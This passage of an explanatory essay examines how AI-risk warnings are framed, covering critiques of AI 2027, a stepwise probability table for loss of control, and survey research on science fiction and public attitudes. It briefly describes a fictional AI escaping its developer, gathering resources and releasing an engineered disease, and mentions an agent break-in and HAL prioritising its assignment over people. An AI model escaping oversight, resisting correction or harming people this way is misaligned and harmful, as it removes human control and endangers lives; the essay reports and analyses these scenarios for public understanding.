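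Critics of *AI 2027* suspect that its story form misleads readers. According to Sun, two of them say that it hides how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Another, who posts on LessWrong as titotal, found errors in the model behind the dates and argued that the scenario creates an illusion of certainty. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, says that the scenario can be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction from the intellectual world of the AI companies, and recommends reading it both ways.

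The AI 2027 team accepts part of this criticism. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of exactly this scenario happening is "extremely small". He told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably differ in many ways, and that with unlimited time the team would have written a whole range of futures. AI 2027 has two endings, and the team later held a contest for alternatives, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. A reader who sees only one scenario will probably give it too much weight despite these caveats. The title can also mislead, and in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

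Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story differently. They argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it, just as anyone can say that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Their story describes one possible route, in which an AI called Sable escapes from an invented company called Galvanic, quietly gathers money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease.

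The story can't support the comparison with ice on its own. We know that the ice will melt because physicists have tested the laws of heat for two centuries, but no one has observed a superintelligence. Vermeer's objection applies here, because someone who is sure of the outcome but not the route is assuming that some route always exists. The book's other chapters argue for that assumption, so they are the part to examine. By Yudkowsky's own 2007 standard, Sable can illustrate the claim but isn't evidence for it.

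### Too vague or too detailed

When CNN asked Coxon for a specific scenario, which he finds hard to convey, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball responded, in effect, "That's all you've got?" and added that he could have made up the story himself without inside knowledge. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, makes a similar complaint, saying that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence.

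More detail might not have helped him. *AI 2027* has dates, sums of money and footnotes, yet Sun had heard people call it "just sci-fi". A person who is told that a general warning lacks a mechanism can add one and then be told that it is a story. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is also valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

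Giving a probability instead of a story doesn't avoid the problem. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that the percentages look mathematical but are "science fiction" for now, though it rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. They say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence.

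Published estimates of the risk from AI give little reason for confidence. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two studies. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 people, including forecasters with unusually good records, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 per cent. The questions differ, but not enough to explain so large a gap. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess. The article also notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

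### Separating the claim from the story

Some of these objections disappear if the person giving the warning separates the core claim and its probability, the steps that lead to it, and any story told to illustrate them. Similarly, in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) asks forecasters to define the event, argue for each step, and state what observations would change their forecast.

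The table gives an example of such a statement for the next twenty years, using invented figures. Each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance | Running total | Whose objections bear on it | What could change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become more capable than people | 50% | 50% | Pinker | Whether models keep improving |
| At least one pursues goals its makers did not intend | 40% | 20% | Zador and LeCun | Tests of what trained systems do in unfamiliar situations |
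| People cannot correct it or switch it off | 50% | 10% | Melanie Mitchell, who blames poor engineering | Tests that leave an exit unlocked |
| Everyone dies as a result | 20% | 2% | Vermeer and Marcus | Studies of pathogens, warheads and food supplies |

The person making this statement gives the core claim, loss of control, a 10 per cent chance and extinction a 2 per cent chance. A headline that calls both "doom" obscures the fact that one is five times as likely as the other. Someone who accepts Vermeer's findings might cut the chance that loss of control leads to extinction from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. That would lower the overall chance of extinction to 0.1 per cent but leave the chance of losing control at 10 per cent.

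Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guesses can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. A person who is asked whether people could switch off an AI system might picture an ordinary chatbot and put the chance of failure at 25 per cent. Multiplying by that figure would give a 5 per cent chance of losing control. In this example the chance should be 10 per cent, because a system that is more capable than people and has the wrong goals is harder to stop than a chatbot.

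The numbers in such a table are still guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies to them. But a critic can now see which guess matters most and ask for the reasons behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes another partial remedy. Tetlock's usual method is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work well for human extinction. He is now involved in a project where AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. For now, the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

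A story can come after the table, labelled as one route among many. A reader can then cross out the story and check whether any figure changes. If the figure for extinction falls, it rested on the story instead of an argument, and the person giving the warning should either supply the argument or lower the number. If Coxon had answered CNN this way, he could have said that the Hugging Face break-in was evidence about the second and third steps but almost none about the fourth.

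## What fiction does to public opinion about AI

The advice to separate a warning from its story matters most if stories change what listeners believe, and many people assume they do. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, says in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that pop culture "has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, wondering whether we would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

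Sceptics of AI risk often complain that Hollywood has frightened the public, while Kelsey Piper and others who take the risk seriously complain that it has made the danger look ridiculous. Films could also have both effects, on different people, or little effect on anyone. Much of the research on these effects concerns autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, so it applies only indirectly to AI that escapes control.

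### The name "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them killer robots, and opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. The accusation assumes that the name makes people more afraid. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested that assumption in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question referred to "robotic weapons" for half the sample and "lethal robots" for the other half. Another asked half about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

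The wording made almost no difference. Of all respondents, about 55 per cent opposed the weapons, including 39 per cent who opposed them strongly, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them whichever name was used. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

A reader of the post worried about the opposite, that comic-book language would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both ideas, and that the name didn't seem to have much effect either way. But if the name frightened some people and amused others, the two reactions could cancel out in the totals.

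Only a few of Carpenter's respondents cited fiction as a reason to fear handing kill decisions to machines. The rest gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, warned against relying on such answers alone in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Many people have no settled opinion, so their answers are unstable, and a person who objects to an autonomous weapon may simply object to weapons. If moral attitudes are often unconscious, as he argues, viewers may also not know that a film shaped theirs.

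Opposition to autonomous weapons shifts when people's beliefs about them change. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons were more error-prone than human-operated ones. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that support varies with context in U.S. experiments, though many of these experiments use terrorist targets, which may make approval look higher than it is.

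### Reminding people of the films

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the effect of the films as well as the name, in a 2018 paper in *International Studies Quarterly* that they also describe on Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and franchises they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, a technique psychologists call priming. The other half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons killer robots.

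Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and among the most devoted fans, opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first.

The link between watching science fiction and opposition is a correlation, and people who worry about machines may choose films about them. The researchers did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans is better evidence that a reminder can change an answer. But that result comes from a small part of the sample, so chance could more easily have produced it.

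The null result for everyone else is less informative than it seems, because most Americans already knew about the Terminator by 2018. The people who weren't reminded of it had probably absorbed the same images as those who were, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder. It can't answer Scharre's question, which would require a comparable country without the films.

Films might also affect negotiations more than public opinion. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events to explore how science fiction affects real-world politics. Interviews can show how people use references to science fiction, but not how negotiations would have gone without them. The influence of films may also differ between countries. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial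 intelligence*, note that studies of public opinion generally cover one country at a time, and that researchers know relatively little about whether popular stories about AI influence different publics.

### Skynet beside a warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested film images and a warning about AI in the same experiment. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI, then randomly assigned them to one of four text conditions and one of four picture conditions. Participants read that AI improves lives, that it brings dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. They saw virtual assistants, friendly household robots, film villains (the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and the robot Ultron from an *Avengers* film), or no pictures. They then said how much they supported developing,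 funding and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 for strong opposition to AI to 4 for strong support.

People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the warning averaged 2.41. The gap is statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, who averaged 2.50. The pictures alone, including Skynet imagery, made no clear difference to people's attitudes toward AI.

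The combination did matter. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning came with the film villains. Those are the extremes of 16 groups, so the gap probably exaggerates the effect. It is better to compare the warning with the villains to the same warning without them. If the warning averaged 2.41 across all four picture groups and 2.22 with the villains, it must have averaged about 2.48 with the others, which is almost the same as with no warning. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, and Bingaman and colleagues tested the combinations together, not this pair alone. But it suggests that most of the drop came from people who saw the warning and the villains together.

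This counts somewhat against the idea that films make people dismiss warnings. If pictures of villains like the Terminator had made the sentence about the end of humanity seem silly, participants who saw them should have supported AI more than those who did not. But the experiment did not measure how likely participants thought a catastrophe was, and someone could find extinction absurd and still become less friendly towards AI. The participants also saw only one sentence and a few still pictures, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

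Experiments with whole stories have found effects, but not always the expected ones. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than people who watched another film. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction and political attitudes. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. But the experiments found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it. A film about rogue AI might likewise change what people think is justified against a machine or its makers without changing how likely they think a takeover is.

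### What science fiction viewers think

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) also reports what first came to mind when the same 1,936 Americans thought about AI. Almost half gave general answers about science and technology, such as robots and computers. About 11 per cent named fiction, but only 35 people, under 2 per cent, named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 56 people, about 3 per cent, said that AI would take over or end the world. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, people who mentioned fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than anyone else.

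Six months later the researchers surveyed 1,205 of the same people again. Repeating the survey can show whether a habit comes before a change of mind, which is better evidence of a cause than a single survey, though people still choose their own habits. Following technology news predicted growing support for AI, while watching science fiction on its own predicted no change.

Viewing did predict change in combination with other habits. The figures here are calculated from the published coefficients, for each of three steps up in viewing from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day but rarely talked about technology, each step went with about 0.20 points more support on a scale of 0 to 4. Among people who talked about technology nearly every day but rarely followed the news, each step went with about 0.25 points less. Viewers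 may take the meaning of a film from the news stories or conversations around it, which would fit the finding that a picture of Skynet mattered only when it appeared beside a sentence. The model's three terms for combinations of habits explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in people's later attitudes, so they are weak evidence.

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 measured support for two technologies and how likely people thought they were. The likelihood measure brings it closer to the core claim about AI. The technologies were mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Both exist only in fiction and proposals. The table shows how much higher people scored on support (0 to 4) and likelihood (0 to 3) for each step up in a habit, after adjusting for age, income, politics and similar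 differences.

| Attitude | Watching science fiction | Feeling immersed in it | Following science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | No clear link | 0.42 |
| Support for terraforming | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Belief that mind uploading is likely | No clear link | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Belief that terraforming is likely | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Frequent viewers of science fiction rated terraforming as slightly more likely than other people did, and mind uploading as about equally likely. This counts against the idea that seeing a technology in films makes people think it impossible. But people who find these technologies exciting may watch more science fiction, which could hide such an effect. Anyone who seldom watched also got an immersion score of zero, so that score partly measures how often people watch. The people most inclined to dismiss an idea as science fiction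 may also be those who never watch any.

Frequent viewers of science fiction don't have one attitude to technology. Earlier studies linked watching it to support for gene editing and therapeutic cloning, but to reservations about robots. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that science fiction viewers were more likely both to support AI art and to believe that the generators would take jobs. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that a person can be keen on a technology and worried about it, so a survey of support alone would be a poor guide to fear.

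### How people respond to warnings about extinction

Warnings about extinction seem to do badly with the general public, but not obviously because of films. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. It concludes that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. It proposes three obstacles: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect extinction with their own lives. None of these involves fiction. The test was also about mobilising people, who may believe a warning without acting on it.

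At the other extreme, the audience of a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was very worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a questionnaire that 89 people filled in both before and after the event. Afterwards, their median estimate was a 70 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. People who chose to attend are not a representative sample of the public, and without a comparison group, the survey can't show how much the event itself changed their minds.

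Neither result measures how common belief in an AI catastrophe is. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), people confronted with apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms, according to the University of Zurich. This is evidence against the argument that such warnings distract the public from those harms. It doesn't show whether the warnings divert legislators' time or research money.

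The message test that deals most directly with films is also the hardest to interpret. In August 2026 the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested a script on focus groups. The plan was to start with people's current worries about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. Engagious had not expected to need a real example of harm to make the catastrophic risks plausible, but found that one made "a real difference". It introduced its example, the Hugging Face break-in, in the second round, and respondents then began to mention films and programmes, from *2001* and *The Terminator* to *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

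In the same round, however, Engagious also changed the script to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. This change may have prompted the film references, as the consultancy suggests, and may have helped make the warning plausible. The break-in may also have had both effects. Because the two changes came in the same round, nobody can separate their effects, and focus groups are too small to measure them.

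None of these studies isolates the effect of calling an AI risk science fiction. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same short account of how people might lose control of AI and varying one added sentence:

| Added sentence | What a comparison with the plain account would show |
|---|---|
| None | (the plain account) |
| The speaker admits that it sounds like science fiction | Whether admitting the likeness helps |
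| The speaker says that it is nothing like *The Terminator* | Whether denying the likeness backfires |
| A critic calls it science fiction | Whether the objection works on listeners |

Half of each group would also read about the Hugging Face break-in, which would separate the effects of the two changes that Engagious made at once. Everyone would then estimate the chance of losing control of AI and, separately, the chance of extinction, and say how much they trusted the speaker. The researchers should compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, in case a sentence alarms some people and amuses others.

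The experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each group at

16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)².

Detecting an effect of 0.17, the size Bingaman and colleagues found for their sentences, takes about 550 people per group, or 4,400 across all eight groups. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 12,800 in total. Young and Carpenter had about 500 people in each half of their sample, so by the same rule their experiment would often have missed effects smaller than about 0.18.

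### Whether to mention the films

Mentioning *The Terminator* when speaking or writing about AI risk probably won't lose the audience by itself. In general samples, neither the label "killer robots" nor a reminder of the films changed opinion. But these results are about weapons, which people already find frightening, and a larger test might find a small effect.

The results from the Skynet pictures suggest that a campaigner could strengthen a warning by putting a picture of a Terminator next to it, as many news editors do. But the picture would add alarm without adding evidence, and anyone who later noticed this would have good reason to trust the campaigner less.

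Telling people that AI risk is unlike the films has the least support. None of the studies here tested this approach, skluug argues that it backfires, and the claim itself is partly wrong.

Somewhat better evidence supports starting with how AI systems work. In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21 per cent of participants said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI. The two most effective definitions taught people that AI detects patterns in data and made them think of it less as a conscious being. The AI in the films is conscious, but the threat model doesn't require that. However, FrameWorks did not test warnings about catastrophe, and a listener who learns only that AI finds patterns may conclude that it is harmless. The speaker still has to explain how such a system could come to resist correction.

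A real incident seems to help with that step, judging by the Engagious groups and research on why events stop seeming absurd once something similar has happened. A speaker could explain what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do without using them as evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Someone will probably bring up films anyway. If it's *2001*, the speaker can agree that HAL also put its assignment ahead of the people around it, then return to the agents.
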